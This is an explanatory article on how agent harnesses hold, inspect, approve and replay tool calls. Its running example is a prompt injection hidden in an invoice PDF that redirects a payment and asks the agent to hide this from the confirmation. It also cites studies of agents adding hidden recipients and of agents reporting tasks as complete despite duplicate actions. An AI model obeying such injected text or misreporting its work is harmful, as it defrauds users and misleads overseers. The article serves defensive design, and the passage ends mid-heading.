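# Inspecting deferred computation and tool calls in AI agent pipelines

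## What a deferred step is and what can be seen of it

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it requests an action, receives the result and continues from there. The model only produces text. It requests an action by writing a tool call, a structured piece of text that contains the name of a tool (such as a web search or a bank transfer) and its arguments, the values the tool will use. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, finds each tool call in the text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

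Every action of an agent exists first as a description. Until something carries it out, it is a deferred step, a term that covers retrievals and planned actions as well as tool calls. The wait may last a few milliseconds, or a weekend if a manager has to approve a payment. Either way, there is time to read the step, check it and stop it. Some steps have to be checked before they run because they cause side effects (changes outside the agent, such as a payment, a deletion or a sent message), and many side effects cannot be undone.

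Developers use the word "harness" loosely. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) defines it by four elements: an agent loop, a tool interface, management of the text that enters the model's context window, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes the harness more simply as the layer that mediates between the model and its environment, but acknowledges that the boundary is not always sharp. Inspection is one of the control mechanisms, but it depends on the tool interface, which turns free-form text into a request with separate parts.

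### One turn of the loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the cycle for developers who build on its Claude models. The developer's program sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a schema that describes the arguments it accepts. The model replies with one or more blocks, each containing a tool name and arguments, and the reply has the stop reason "tool_use". The program runs the tools, adds their results to the conversation and sends the conversation back. This repeats until a reply has a different stop reason. The model receives each tool's schema and results but never its code.

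The raw text shows the break between request and execution more clearly. OpenAI documents the format that its gpt-oss models write, using a question about the weather in San Francisco as the example. The model first writes a line of reasoning that says it needs the weather function. This is its chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer or tool call. It then writes a second message addressed to `functions.get_current_weather`, with the body `{"location":"San Francisco"}` and a special marker at the end. The marker signals a call and also stops text generation. At that point no request has reached any weather service. The harness still has to run the function, add the output (sunny, 20 degrees) to the same text as a new message, and start the model again.

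Some tools break this order. Anthropic runs web search, web fetching and code execution on its own servers, and the reply usually contains both the call and its result, so the developer can't hold the call for inspection before it runs. In a few cases the developer does get control back before then, for instance when the model requests a server tool and one of the developer's own tools in the same group. Otherwise only the operator of the harness can inspect the step in advance, and everyone else can only read about it in a log afterwards.

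### The March invoice

One errand will serve as the example from here on. A company's office assistant is an agent with access to the mailbox and the bank account, and an employee tells it to pay the March invoice of a supplier, Alder Paper, and to email a confirmation. If all goes well the agent makes four calls:

```
search_mail(query="Alder Paper invoice March")
read_attachment(file="alder-march.pdf")
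pay(payee="Alder Paper", account="...4471", amount=1840.00)
send_mail(to="Alder Paper accounts", body="We have paid your March invoice.")
```

*EPISTEME* (2026), a design for coding agents, makes the model choose one of seven types for each shell command before the command runs. Three types are read-only (collecting information, testing a hypothesis, verifying finished work) and four change state (setting up, making a lasting change, reverting one, cleaning up). In the errand, searching and reading would count as collecting information, while paying and sending would count as lasting changes.

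The employee never mentioned an account number or an amount. The agent takes both from the PDF, which someone outside the company wrote. Suppose the PDF contains a note in small grey type telling AI assistants that the supplier has changed banks, that they should use the account ending 9026, and that they should leave this out of the confirmation. This is a prompt injection, which is text that someone puts in data the agent reads so that the model will treat it as an instruction. It can work because the file's contents enter the same running text as the employee's request. The gpt-oss models rank tool output last, below system, developer and user messages and the model's own messages. But the model itself has to apply this ranking when instructions conflict, and nothing in the format prevents a sentence in a PDF from influencing the next call.

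If the injection succeeds, the third call still names the right tool, supplier and amount, but it differs from the correct call by four digits.

### Stored as a function, or stored as data

Programmers had to represent postponed work long before there were agents. Compilers for ALGOL 60, a programming language of the early 1960s, used thunks, small functions that wrap a calculation so that it runs only when something needs its result. The alternative is to write down which operation to perform and with what values. In Python, the payment could wait in either form:

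```python
later = lambda: pay("Alder Paper", account, amount)   # a thunk

later = {"tool": "pay",                               # data
         "args": {"payee": "Alder Paper",
                  "account": "...4471",
                  "amount": 1840.00}}
```

The rest of the program can only run the thunk. The names `account` and `amount` inside it refer to values elsewhere in memory, which may change before the function runs. A programmer could read those values with a debugger, but even then no general procedure can decide whether two functions do the same thing. The second form is a record, which software can print, compare with an approved copy, edit to change the amount, save to disk overnight or discard.

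A record does nothing by itself, so other code has to look up the operation and run it. In 1972, John C. Reynolds described the general conversion of functions into records, which he called defunctionalization. A program contains finitely many function definitions, so each can have its own identifier, and a single `apply` function uses the identifier to select the right code to run. Any outside values that a function relied on become explicit arguments. Tool calling works the same way. The model can only write text, so its requests are records from the start, and the harness acts as `apply`.

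A case from outside agent security shows what the record form buys. Laurent and Platzer (2025), in *A Modular Foundation for Building LLM-Enabled Software*, propose "oracular programming", in which a programmer writes a strategy with open choice points and language models fill in the choices. Their Python framework, Delphyne, turns a strategy into a tree of possible choices and replays the strategy from the beginning whenever it computes a new branch. The replay has to come out the same each time. A direct call to an automated theorem prover with a time limit would spoil this, since the prover might finish on one run and time out on the next. The programmer therefore wraps the call in an effect with the name Compute:

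```python
res = yield from compute(call_z3_prover)(formula)
```

This line produces a special query instead of running the prover. The query holds the function's full identifier and a serialized dictionary of its arguments (one that software can store and reload). Another part of the program executes the query when it needs the result, and can keep the answer for reuse. Laurent and Platzer built this for purity, replay and caching, not for security review. But a cache works only if software can tell when two requests are identical, and a reviewer who has approved one payment needs the same ability. Like a tool call, the query identifies a function, here `call_z3_prover`, without containing its code, so if someone edits the function before the query runs, the same query will run the new code.

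Theory adds a further limit, on how far ahead anyone can read. In the standard treatment of effects in functional programming, which van den Berg and Schrijvers (2023), in *A Framework for Higher-Order Effects & Handlers*, extend, a program that is about to do something has this type:

$$Op : \underbrace{\sigma\, b}_{\text{operation}} \rightarrow \underbrace{(b \rightarrow Free\ \sigma\ a)}_{\text{continuation}} \rightarrow Free\ \sigma\ a$$

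The operation is data, for example "read the stored value" or "overwrite it with 5". The continuation is a function that takes the operation's result, of type *b*, and returns the rest of the program. An inspector can read the operation immediately, but can learn what comes next only by supplying a result and looking at what the continuation returns. For example, when an agent has just requested `read_attachment`, an inspector can see the call but not the payment that will follow, which does not exist yet because it depends on what is in the PDF. Van den Berg and Schrijvers also cover latent effects, which are operations that contain a whole computation to be run later. An inspector can read the outer record of such an operation, but may not be able to read the computation inside it, which is the part that matters.

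Because a separate handler determines what each operation does, a system can intervene before the operation runs. *Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts* (2025) applies this separation to scripts that use language models. The script states abstract operations, and a stack of handlers determines how each one runs. A handler placed in front to check each operation before acting serves as a gate, the point where a harness allows a pending call, denies it or passes it to someone else. A gate can also edit the call. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a "modify" operation that replaces a proposed action *a* with a rewritten *a′* before it takes effect, for example by swapping a sensitive identifier in an argument for a stand-in token. The agent then continues as if *a′* had been its own request, so anyone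 who later studies the agent's behaviour needs a log of both versions.

### The queue, the plan and the network

A pending call comes at the end of a longer process, and each earlier stage leaves less to read. The harness holds pending calls in a queue until a decision or an outside result arrives. According to Pydantic's *Deferred Tools*, the documentation of a Python library for building agents, each entry contains the tool's name, the arguments as the model sent them, and a unique ID that later links the decision to the call. This is all plain data, which the harness can display in full. But the queue covers only what passes through the harness. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* distinguishes permissions, which determine what an agent may do without asking, from the sandbox, the enforced technical boundary around its processes. Approval rules cannot control a process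 that has escaped the sandbox.

The queued calls may come from a plan, which describes several future steps with their order and conditions, or from a program. Under Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, Claude writes code that calls tools from inside a container, without returning to the model after each call. Laurent and Platzer see a wider move in this direction, partly because tool outputs can carry sensitive data or injected prompts into the model's context, and partly because software can analyse a program and run it in a sandbox. Since a plan or program is text, a static check, which examines the text without running it, can inspect calls that have not yet reached the queue.

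Many frameworks lose this advantage. *ETAS* (2026) criticizes them for wiring together model queries, tool calls and human approvals as opaque library objects, which is the thunk problem on a larger scale. It proposes a programming language whose compiler collects the effects a program may request and checks them against a permitted order. Even in a fully readable program, which branch runs can depend on values known only at run time, so the compiler leaves a monitor in place for those cases.

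The neural network that wrote the plan is hard to inspect for a different reason. At each layer, for each token (a word or piece of a word), the model computes a list of numbers, its hidden state, from which it produces its output. Whoever runs the model can record all of these numbers, but nobody can yet fully explain what they mean. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says that individual neurons are poor units of interpretation, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that existing methods give partial explanations, and only for processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities. Researchers can train probes, small classifiers that read a single property from hidden states, but reading one property falls well short of explaining why the agent chose account 9026.

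The chain of thought is legible and often comes directly before the call, but it is another output of the same network, so showing that it agrees with the computation that selected the call requires separate evidence. It may also be discarded. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* tells developers to keep the reasoning in the model's input during a series of tool calls and to drop it after the final answer, so an inspector can read it afterwards only if the harness saved a copy.

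### Four questions about a pending call

Suppose the harness is now holding the `pay` call. An inspector can tell what the call will do from its name and arguments only if no value is left to be chosen later. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a specification for high-risk actions, counts an action as complete only when "every execution-relevant parameter has a concrete committed value". A call to pay "the amount on the invoice" would not meet this requirement, because something would have to choose the figure after the check. The inspector also has to know what the code behind `pay` does, for instance whether it sends the money at once or schedules a transfer that the bank can still cancel.

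The payee came from the employee, and the account and the amount came from the PDF, but the call doesn't show this. The same four digits could have come from the employee, the supplier or an attacker, so the harness has to record their provenance (a value's source and the steps it passed through) outside the call. That is hard when a source label gets lost on the way. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* (2026) studies this problem on Android phones, where the native interface between an agent and the apps it reads can omit the label. It tests a monitor that relies on signed records of which application supplied the content.

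Access to the `pay` tool does not establish that a given call was authorized. *From Observations to Authorized Actions* cites earlier work which found that frameworks may control which tools are available without authorizing the arguments of a particular call. *From Intent to Execution Grant* formalizes the stricter requirement as a test of an action *x* against a stated intent *I*. The intent must be well formed and come from an authorized issuer, the time must fall within its window, and *x* must be complete. The scope of the action must lie within the scope of the intent, written Scope(*x*) ⊑ Scope(*I*). The action may add only details that the intent allows it to fill in, and it must respect every constraint that the intent marks as fixed. An intent to pay Alder Paper up to €2,000 before the end of April would allow a payment of €1,840 on the 12th but not one of €18,400. Passing the test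 shows that *x* agrees with *I*, but not that *I* captured what the employee meant.

Finally, the call that runs may differ from the one the approver saw. Pydantic's library can show an approver the validated arguments, which are the model's arguments after checks and any rewriting. But when an approved call resumes, the library validates the model's original arguments again. If a rewriting step also depends on something else, such as the time or an account balance, the tool can receive different values from the ones the approver saw. For example, a step that converts the invoice into dollars at the current rate would produce a different amount if the rate changed while the call was waiting for approval. Agents that operate a web browser have a similar problem, since a click aimed at one button can land on another if the page has shifted. The runtime in *Secure-CUA* (2026) therefore compares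 the page address, the layout and a masked screenshot with the page state the model used to choose the action, and blocks the click if it detects a change.

Many of these checks would not catch the injected invoice. The call to pay account 9026 is complete, the employee did order a payment to Alder Paper, the amount is within the limit, and the harness will run exactly what it displays. Provenance shows that the account number came from an outside file, but the genuine number would have come from one too. To tell the two numbers apart, the inspector needs information from outside the call and the PDF, such as the bank details on the last Alder Paper invoice the company paid.

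## Holding a tool call until it is decided, then running exactly that call

To hold the Alder Paper payment for a decision, the harness has to stop between reading the model's request and running the tool. The model proposes the call, the harness validates its arguments against the tool's schema, and the gate holds it. A rule, another model or a person then approves or rejects the call. If it is approved, the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the model.

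A tool call can pass schema validation and still fail. A schema for `pay` can require a positive amount and an account number in the right format, but a payment of €1,840 from an account with €900 can meet both requirements and still not go through. *Prefix Executability* (2026), a method for evaluating agents call by call, counts a call as executable only if it fits the schema, meets every explicit precondition in the current state, and refers only to earlier values that exist and have the right type. The state can change while a call is held, so a precondition met when the call is checked may no longer be met when it runs.

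*UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovery after failures, divides execution into sending a request over the network, the lasting change on the remote service, and the task's intended effect. Here, those are the request to the bank, the debit, and the settled invoice. If the bank's reply gets lost on the way back, the harness has a record only of sending the request.

### How current frameworks hold a call

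Mistral AI's *Human-in-the-loop* documents one of the simplest versions. The developer lists the tools that need approval under `requires_confirmation`. When the model calls one of them, the API returns an entry without running the tool. The entry gives the tool's name, the exact arguments, an ID for the call and a status of "pending".

The developer's program answers with the ID and either "allow" or "deny". If the decision will arrive in a separate request, the program can save the pending state and rebuild it later. The answer doesn't include the tool call's arguments, so it matches the approver's intent only if the arguments stored under that ID stay the same.

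Pydantic sorts deferred calls into two lists. Calls under `approvals` wait for permission, and calls under `calls` wait for a result from elsewhere, such as a background worker or the user's browser. An inspector has to treat the lists differently because a tool whose call goes under `calls` typically schedules its background task before it signals that the call is deferred. The work may therefore have begun by the time the call appears as pending.

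A program can resolve either kind of pending call by ending the agent's run, collecting answers and starting a new run with the old message history. Alternatively, it can register a handler, a function that answers the pending calls while the run stays open. According to Pydantic's *Handle Deferred Tool Calls*, a handler can also pass a token to whoever will answer, for instance by attaching it to the buttons of a Slack message. If a time limit passes before an answer arrives, the library denies every pending approval and notifies the model that no decision arrived.

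Mastra, a TypeScript framework, saves a snapshot of the suspended run, but the snapshot survives a restart only with persistent storage, because the default store keeps it in memory. Mastra's *Human-in-the-loop* describes a pause before the tool's code starts and another partway through, when the tool calls `suspend()`. With the later pause, part of the tool has already run when the approver sees the request, and the code after `suspend()` will run too unless the tool returns immediately. If several calls are waiting and the program leaves out the call ID, Mastra resumes the most recent one, which may not be the one shown to the approver.

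Cloudflare, which runs applications on its own network, allows much longer waits. In its *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a workflow calls `waitForApproval()` and can stay paused for months or years without keeping an agent running. The document's example waits up to seven days, then escalates to a manager.

Pausing is harder when the model has written a program that makes several calls, because the pause falls in the middle of running code. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a runtime that handles this by logging each call the program makes to an outside service. When the program reaches a call that needs approval, the runtime records the call as pending and aborts the program. After approval, the runtime runs the same program again from the top, but completed calls return their recorded results instead of running again. When the program reaches the approved call, the runtime executes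 it and the program continues.

None of these mechanisms shows that anyone reviewed a call, so an auditor who finds an approval gate still has to read the code that answers it. The first handler in Pydantic's documentation is one line, `requests.build_results(approve_all=True)`, and Mastra's quickstart approves every request as soon as it appears. These are sensible teaching examples, but they would fill a log with approvals that nobody reviewed. The name attached to an approval may also be unreliable. Pydantic's `answered_by` field holds whatever the answering program put there, without a check, and in Cloudflare's expense example the caller passes in the approver's name as an argument.

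### The record of a pending call

For the payment, a record that lets someone decide could look like this:

```json
{
  "id": "pc-0412",
  "requester": "m.ruiz, through office-assistant",
  "tool": "pay",
  "tool_version": "3.2",
  "arguments": {
    "payee": "Alder Paper",
    "account": "...4471",
    "amount": 1840.00
  },
  "target": "bank transfer from company account ...0082",
  "current_state": {
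    "balance_eur": 12460.00,
    "march_invoice": "unpaid",
    "read_at": "2026-04-10T16:05"
  },
  "expected_change": {
    "balance_eur": 10620.00,
    "march_invoice": "paid",
    "reversible": false
  },
  "expires": "2026-04-13T12:00"
}
```

The example shortens the account numbers, which a real record would hold in full. The record includes the tool's version in case someone edits the code behind `pay` while the call is on hold.

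The model supplied only the tool's name and the arguments. The harness should fill in the rest from sources the model can't write to: the requester from the login session, the balance from the bank, and the invoice's status from the accounting system. The tool's author can state whether the call is reversible. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) has authors declare each tool as pure (it computes from its arguments alone), read, write or destructive, and flag whether it is idempotent, meaning that calling it twice leaves the same state as calling it once.

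Many systems would show the approver a prompt like "Continue with payment?", which reads the same whether the money is going to account 4471 or 9026, and whether the amount is €1,840 or €18,400. In *An AI agent's biometric approval needs an expiration clock*, Tsipursky objects to prompts like "Continue with agent action" for this reason and wants the screen to show the recipient, the exact change and the amount of money at stake.

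*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) measured how much an approver's decision depends on where the description of the call comes from. In one case, a user asks an agent to email a report to a manager, and the agent adds a hidden second recipient. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All 15 approved the call when shown the agent's own description, which left out the extra recipient, and all 15 refused it when shown a card that separate software had built from the call itself. Over a wider set of attacks, the card raised the share caught from 30% to 98%, though the models also refused 16% of harmless calls that looked similar, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material. All the approvers were models, so these results may not apply to people.

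### Making the approval fit one call

If the manager approves pc-0412, another part of the system may still be able to change the arguments before the harness sends the payment, for instance by editing the saved conversation. European payment rules from 2018, which Kodathala and colleagues take as a model, address a similar problem by requiring the code that confirms a remote payment to depend on the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

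For tool calls, the equivalent is a hash, a short number computed from a text in such a way that, in practice, any change to the text produces a different number. The gate hashes the call when it shows it and again before running it. In the design by Kodathala and colleagues, a function Canon turns the call *q* into a standard description Δ, and the hash is

$$h = \text{SHA-256}(\text{JCS}(\Delta)), \qquad \Delta = \text{Canon}(q)$$

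SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. JCS, the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, standardizes details that don't affect meaning, such as the order of the fields and whether the amount is written as 1840.00 or 1840. Without it, two copies of the same payment could have different hashes. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit writes decimal numbers the way Python does, and Kodathala and colleagues found that three of five sample numbers would hash differently under a checker written in another language. This kind of error doesn't let bad calls through, but it would stop valid payments.

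Δ includes the arguments, recipients, user, session and expiry time, but not any explanation the agent wrote. The hash should exclude the balance in the payment record, because otherwise any unrelated card payment over the weekend would cancel the approval. The balance should be a condition that the harness tests again later.

After approval, the gateway runs the copy it stored. If the agent sends the arguments again and they hash differently, the gateway refuses the call. Mastra recommends a similar check, but the developer has to write the hook that performs it. The hook compares a fingerprint of the tool name and arguments with a list of approved fingerprints and deletes the matching entry on use.

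Kodathala and colleagues also audited ten agent runtimes. They could test the link between approval and arguments in eight approval mechanisms. The link held in three and partly held in one. The other four, including LangGraph and Pydantic AI, allowed the call to change after approval. In Pydantic AI, the program that resumes a run supplies the message history, and the library runs the call with the arguments it finds there. The audit measured default behaviour, so a team can close several of these gaps by storing approvals carefully and resuming runs only from a trusted service. It didn't cover Mistral, Mastra or Cloudflare.

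Some changes to a call after the model proposes it are legitimate. Pydantic lets whoever answers an approval request replace the model's arguments, which is useful when a manager wants to pay only half of an amount now. The hash then has to cover the edited version. Anyone who obtains the token can also rewrite the call as well as decide it, so Pydantic tells developers to guard the token like a password and to check the approver's identity in their own code.

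None of the ten runtimes produced a signed approval that an outsider could verify. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026) proposes a format for such approvals, each tied to one exact action, but it is an individual's draft and not a standard.

### Ten units become forty

Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves a purchase of replacement machinery and a spreadsheet that someone revises two minutes later. Suppose the employee approved 10 motors at €600 each, €6,000 in total. The agent took the quantity from a planning sheet, which now lists 40. What happens next depends on how the harness stored the call.

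If the agent rereads the sheet and submits a new call with `quantity=40`, the order comes to €24,000. The hash no longer matches, so the gate blocks the call. A limit on the price per motor would not have caught this, because each motor still costs €600.

A hash of the arguments protects the quantity only if the arguments contain it. If the pending call instead contains a reference, such as `quantity_from="plan!C7"`, its text and hash are the same before and after the edit. Every comparison passes, and the supplier receives an order for 40 under an approval for 10.

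With `quantity=10` in the stored call, the harness orders 10 motors, exactly as approved. But the company now needs 40, and the employee might have decided differently had she known. To catch this, the approval has to depend on the sheet as well as on the call. *Loop Engineering* (2026), a design for coding agents, treats an approval as a receipt *r* and tests it against the current state *G*:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{valid}(r,G) \Leftrightarrow\; & \text{trusted}(r.actor) \wedge r.target = \text{target}(G) \\ & \wedge\; r.version = H(G) \wedge \text{allowed}(r.action, r.scope) \\ & \wedge\; \neg r.consumed \wedge \text{fresh}(r,G)\end{aligned}$$

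The approver must be on the list of trusted people, the target must be the same, the action must lie within the receipt's scope, and the receipt must be unused and unexpired. For the motor order, the relevant condition is *r.version = H(G)*. In the original design, *H(G)* identifies a version of the code, but for the order it could be a hash of the sheet. If the quantity changes, so does the hash, and the employee gets a new request.

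This can be too strict. If the hash covers the whole sheet, a corrected typo in another row will cancel the approval, and people who keep receiving the same request will start approving it without reading it. It would be better to hash only the cells the order depends on, here the item, quantity and delivery address.

Other conditions need to be tested again, but the values don't have to match the earlier ones. The account has to hold at least €6,000, whatever its balance was on Friday. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, tells developers to read prices, stock and policy again after a long pause. People's circumstances also change. In an example from Vivek Vuppala's Biometric Update article, *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an employee asks for access to a client's dashboard. When approval arrives, the service that grants access takes the details from the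 stored record, then checks that she is still assigned to that client and that the approver still has authority over the dashboard.

Even a fresh check leaves a gap before the action, and security researchers call the resulting errors time-of-check to time-of-use flaws. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies them in agents that use several tools. In its first defence, a language model labels in advance which ordered pairs of tools could form a risky check and use, and a monitor halts the agent when such a pair comes up. A second defence fuses the two tools into one, so that the model has no turn between them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that these measures and rewritten prompts together reduced the share of executed runs with such flaws from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies the same flaw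 within a single click of a browser agent.

The gap between checking the condition and making the change closes only if the service does both in one operation. For example, an ordering system could accept the request "order 10 motors if the plan is still at version 7" and reject it if the version has changed. If the system doesn't support conditional requests like this, the harness can't add them from outside.

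The harness could also reach 40 motors by running the approved call for 10 four times, and every hash would match each time. An approval therefore has to work only once. It also needs its own time limit. The seven days in Cloudflare's example limit how long the workflow waits for an answer, not how long an unused approval stays valid, for which Tsipursky suggests something like five minutes. In five of the runtimes that Kodathala and colleagues audited, an approval worked once in an ordinary run, but worked again if someone restored the run to an earlier saved state, because restoring it removed the record of the approval's use.

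### Running a step twice

A call can also repeat without anyone reusing an approval, because of how frameworks resume. LangGraph arranges an agent's work as a graph of functions, which it calls nodes. A node pauses by calling `interrupt()`. The library saves the state of the graph, but not the line the function had reached. As LangChain explains, when the answer comes, the whole node starts again from the beginning. Take a node like this:

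```python
def settle_invoice(state):
    send_mail("Alder Paper accounts", "Payment is on its way.")
    approved = interrupt({"tool": "pay", "amount": 1840.00})
    if approved:
        pay("Alder Paper", state["account"], 1840.00)
```

The supplier gets the email before anyone has approved the payment, and a second copy when the manager answers, even if the answer is no. Another `interrupt()` further down would cause a third. LangChain advises putting side effects after the interrupt or in a separate node, and making any that must come before it idempotent. It also recommends wrapping side effects in tasks, which the library handles separately when it resumes a workflow.

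If a node contains several interrupts, LangGraph matches answers to interrupts by position. A developer might have a node ask about the email and then the payment, but skip the email question under some condition. If that condition changes between passes, the manager's yes to the email could be applied to the payment. LangChain warns against skipping or reordering interrupts.

Cloudflare's Code Mode also restarts from the top, but it checks more. Each logged call has a sequence number, and on every pass the call with a given number must have the same service, method and arguments. If a call on the second pass has a different amount, the runtime stops with an error. A program that depends on the clock or on random numbers can fail this check by accident, so Cloudflare provides a function that records such values once.

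If the program read the bank balance on Friday, the pass that runs after approval on Monday uses the recorded Friday balance, even if the balance has fallen since. A developer can mark idempotent reads that take little compute so that they run again. Otherwise, the code behind `pay` has to check the balance itself.

Some systems, including Temporal, DBOS and Prefect, recover from a crash by replaying the run, which can repeat the decision too. Pydantic warns that replay will call a simple handler again, so a person might have to answer twice and might answer differently the second time. A handler that takes a token avoids this where the system can record the answer, but Pydantic's integrations with those three systems don't support this yet and reject the wait.

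A log cannot show whether a call took effect if the machine crashes during the call. Code Mode marks a call as `executing` before it starts and as `applied` once it has the result. If the machine crashes in between, the mark stays `executing` whether or not the bank moved the money. A timeout creates the same uncertainty. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) studied what agents do in this situation, using six simulated services, 12 kinds of fault, nine models and 25,930 runs. A hidden ledger recorded what each service had actually done.

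The natural response is to check whether the payment went through and retry only if it didn't. When only the reply was lost, the strongest models did this and duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the first request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. The check found nothing, so the agent sent a second request, and both arrived.

Li proves that checking before a retry cannot prevent duplicate requests in general. Suppose the first request is lost in one case and takes effect after a delay δ in another. An agent that finishes the task in the first case must send a second request within some time *T*. Let λ be the time before a change becomes visible. If δ is greater than *T* + λ, the agent sees the same thing in both cases until it retries, so it retries in both, and in the second case the payment happens twice. Waiting before a retry prevents this only if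 someone knows the longest possible delay.

The remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request. A service that has already acted on a key returns the original result instead of acting again. Li compared the services as they were, with keys on only two of them, with versions that accepted a key on every write that needed one. The table gives the percentage of runs with a duplicate, over four models:

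| What went wrong | Few keys | Keys on every write |
|---|---|---|
| Request ran, reply lost | 9 | 4 |
| Request ran, service reported an error | 21 | 6 |
| Request still on its way at the timeout | 61 | 9 |
| Half of a batch ran | 25 | 0 |
| Network delivered the request twice | 74 | 7 |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or made up a new key for the retry. When agents retried a delayed request with its original key, none of the 432 retries caused a duplicate. Li suggests that the harness fix one key for each intended action, and the record's identifier, pc-0412, would work as that key. Li's billing service also follows the convention of rejecting a request that reuses a key with different parameters, so the service checks the arguments a second time.

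If a service doesn't accept keys, it is safer for the agent to stop and ask a person. Agents in the study duplicated fewer writes on a service they couldn't check (13%) than on services they could (28 to 31%), because they usually called a person when they couldn't check. The agents' own reports were little help in finding duplicates, since the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had one.

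Keys also affect what "single use" should mean. *Agenra* (2026), a language for authorizing agents' actions, issues permits that each match one operation and its exact arguments, and a permit counts as used even if the tool fails. This is safe, but after a timeout the manager would have to approve the same payment again. With a key, the harness can retry under the original approval, because the bank will make the payment only once however many times it receives the request. Similarly, an identical retry of Vuppala's access request returns the original tracking number.

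### Previews and reversal

In a dry run, a tool does everything except make the change. For a file edit, it can show the exact lines that would change. For a database update, it can run the command, count the affected rows and roll it back. For the payment, it can show the balance falling from €12,460 to €10,620, and perhaps a fee that isn't in the arguments.

The preview depends on code that the tool's author wrote for previews. If that code checks the balance but not whether the receiving account exists, a payment to a closed account will look fine. The preview code may also read the system's state differently from the code that runs later. Kodathala and colleagues cite a report of approvals in which a symbolic link, a file name that points to another file, led somewhere other than the dialog had shown. A preview also covers only what its author thought to check. For example, the new balance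 is still €10,620 with account 9026 in the call.

Some systems stage several effects before releasing any, instead of only previewing single calls. *Cordon* (2026) runs a task as a transaction and checks the origin of the data, the agent's authority and all pending effects together before external actions go out. For the errand, an inspector could see a payment to a new account next to an email that doesn't mention the change. Staging is limited when one action needs the result of another. If the email has to quote the bank's reference number, the agent can't write it until the payment has gone through.

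Once a change has happened, the only option left is to undo it, which takes preparation. *CoAgent* (2026) has developers write each tool in three parts, which save whatever an undo would need, make the change, and reverse it. For example, deleting a database is reversible only if the first part made a copy. *Atomix* (2026) gives the example of a holiday booking, where the agent can get a refund on the flight hold and cancel the hotel for a fee, but can't take back the confirmation email. CoAgent classes external mail and payments as unrecoverable and holds them until every agent earlier in its ordering has committed its work.

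Cloudflare's version relies on a `revert` function for each method. In Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates*, reverting a saved document deletes it, which doesn't help anyone who has already read it. On a rollback, the runtime goes through the completed calls in reverse order and skips those without a `revert`. It then marks the whole execution `rolled_back` if it reversed at least one call, so a run can be marked `rolled_back` even though its payment was not reversed. A `revert` for `pay` could do little more than ask the bank to recall the transfer or the recipient to send the money back, and the owner of account 9026 has no reason to agree.

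## Checking a whole plan before any step runs

A gate that holds one call at a time can't check the Alder Paper payment until the agent has read the PDF and chosen an account number. An inspector can see the payment earlier only if the agent writes down its later steps before taking the first one, which most agents don't do.

### One action at a time, or a program first

The usual design is ReAct, which dates from 2022 and follows the loop of request and result described earlier. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write it out for agents that use websites:

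```
while not done:
    obs = observe_page()
    act = LLM(goal, history, obs)
    execute(act)
    history.append((obs, act))
```

An inspector can read only `act`. The loop works well on pages that nobody described in advance, but it also shows the model whatever an attacker wrote on the page just as the model picks its next action.

An agent can instead write the whole job as a program and then run it. For the invoice, that could be:

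```python
def pay_invoice(supplier, month):
    mail    = search_mail(f"{supplier} invoice {month}")
    invoice = read_attachment(mail.file)
    record  = get_supplier(supplier)
    if invoice.account == record.account:
        pay(supplier, record.account, invoice.amount)
        send_mail(supplier, f"Paid to {record.account}.")
    else:
        ask_employee("Bank details differ", invoice, record)
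```

Here `get_supplier` reads the company's own list of suppliers and their bank details. Nobody knows yet which account number is in the PDF, but a reviewer can see from the program that money can go only to the account on file, and that the employee will hear about any mismatch. The reviewer can also notice missing steps, such as a check for whether the company has already paid the invoice.

Some agents write their plan in ordinary sentences and then work through it with a ReAct loop, which gives an inspector much less to check. A step like "pay the supplier" doesn't specify which account to pay. Piet and colleagues also point out that a model still decides how to carry out each step while it reads live pages, so an injection can steer it.

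### Soteria: a plan as states and guards

Software can also analyse a program that a person can read. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to prove a plan safe before any tool runs. The model writes its plan in a small language that resembles Python. The plan consists of states, which are stages of the job, and transitions between them. Each transition performs at most one action, usually a tool call. A transition may also have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must be true before the plan can take it. Every path ends in either an accepting state, where the task is complete, or a halting state, where the agent can't safely continue.

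Soteria checks the plan against two sets of rules. A tool contract covers a single call. It has a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the output, so a payment tool might require a positive amount and promise a confirmation number. A policy specification is a logical formula about the trace, the ordered record of calls with their arguments and results. One airline rule is that an agent must confirm that the passenger hasn't flown any of the flights before it cancels a reservation:

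$$\forall c{:}\text{Cancel-Resv}.\; \exists c'{:}\text{No-Flown}.\;\; c' \prec c \,\wedge\, c'.rid = c.rid \,\wedge\, c'.r = \text{true}$$

Before any call *c* cancels a reservation, a call *c′* to the No-Flown tool with the same reservation ID must have returned true.

A company could write a similar rule for payments:

$$\forall p{:}\text{pay}.\; \exists s{:}\text{get\_supplier}.\;\; s \prec p \,\wedge\, s.payee = p.payee \,\wedge\, s.r.account = p.account$$

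The program above satisfies this formula. A plan that copies the account straight from the PDF violates it, whatever the PDF contains, so the verifier would reject that plan before the agent opened the mailbox. Most of the earlier checks on the single call let account 9026 through because they had no value to compare it with, and this rule requires the plan to fetch one.

In Soteria, a language model drafts the contracts and formulas from policy documents and tool descriptions. People then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the drafts and add what is missing. This took He and colleagues a few hours for each of their three test domains, and the same rules apply to every task in a domain.

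### The three static checks

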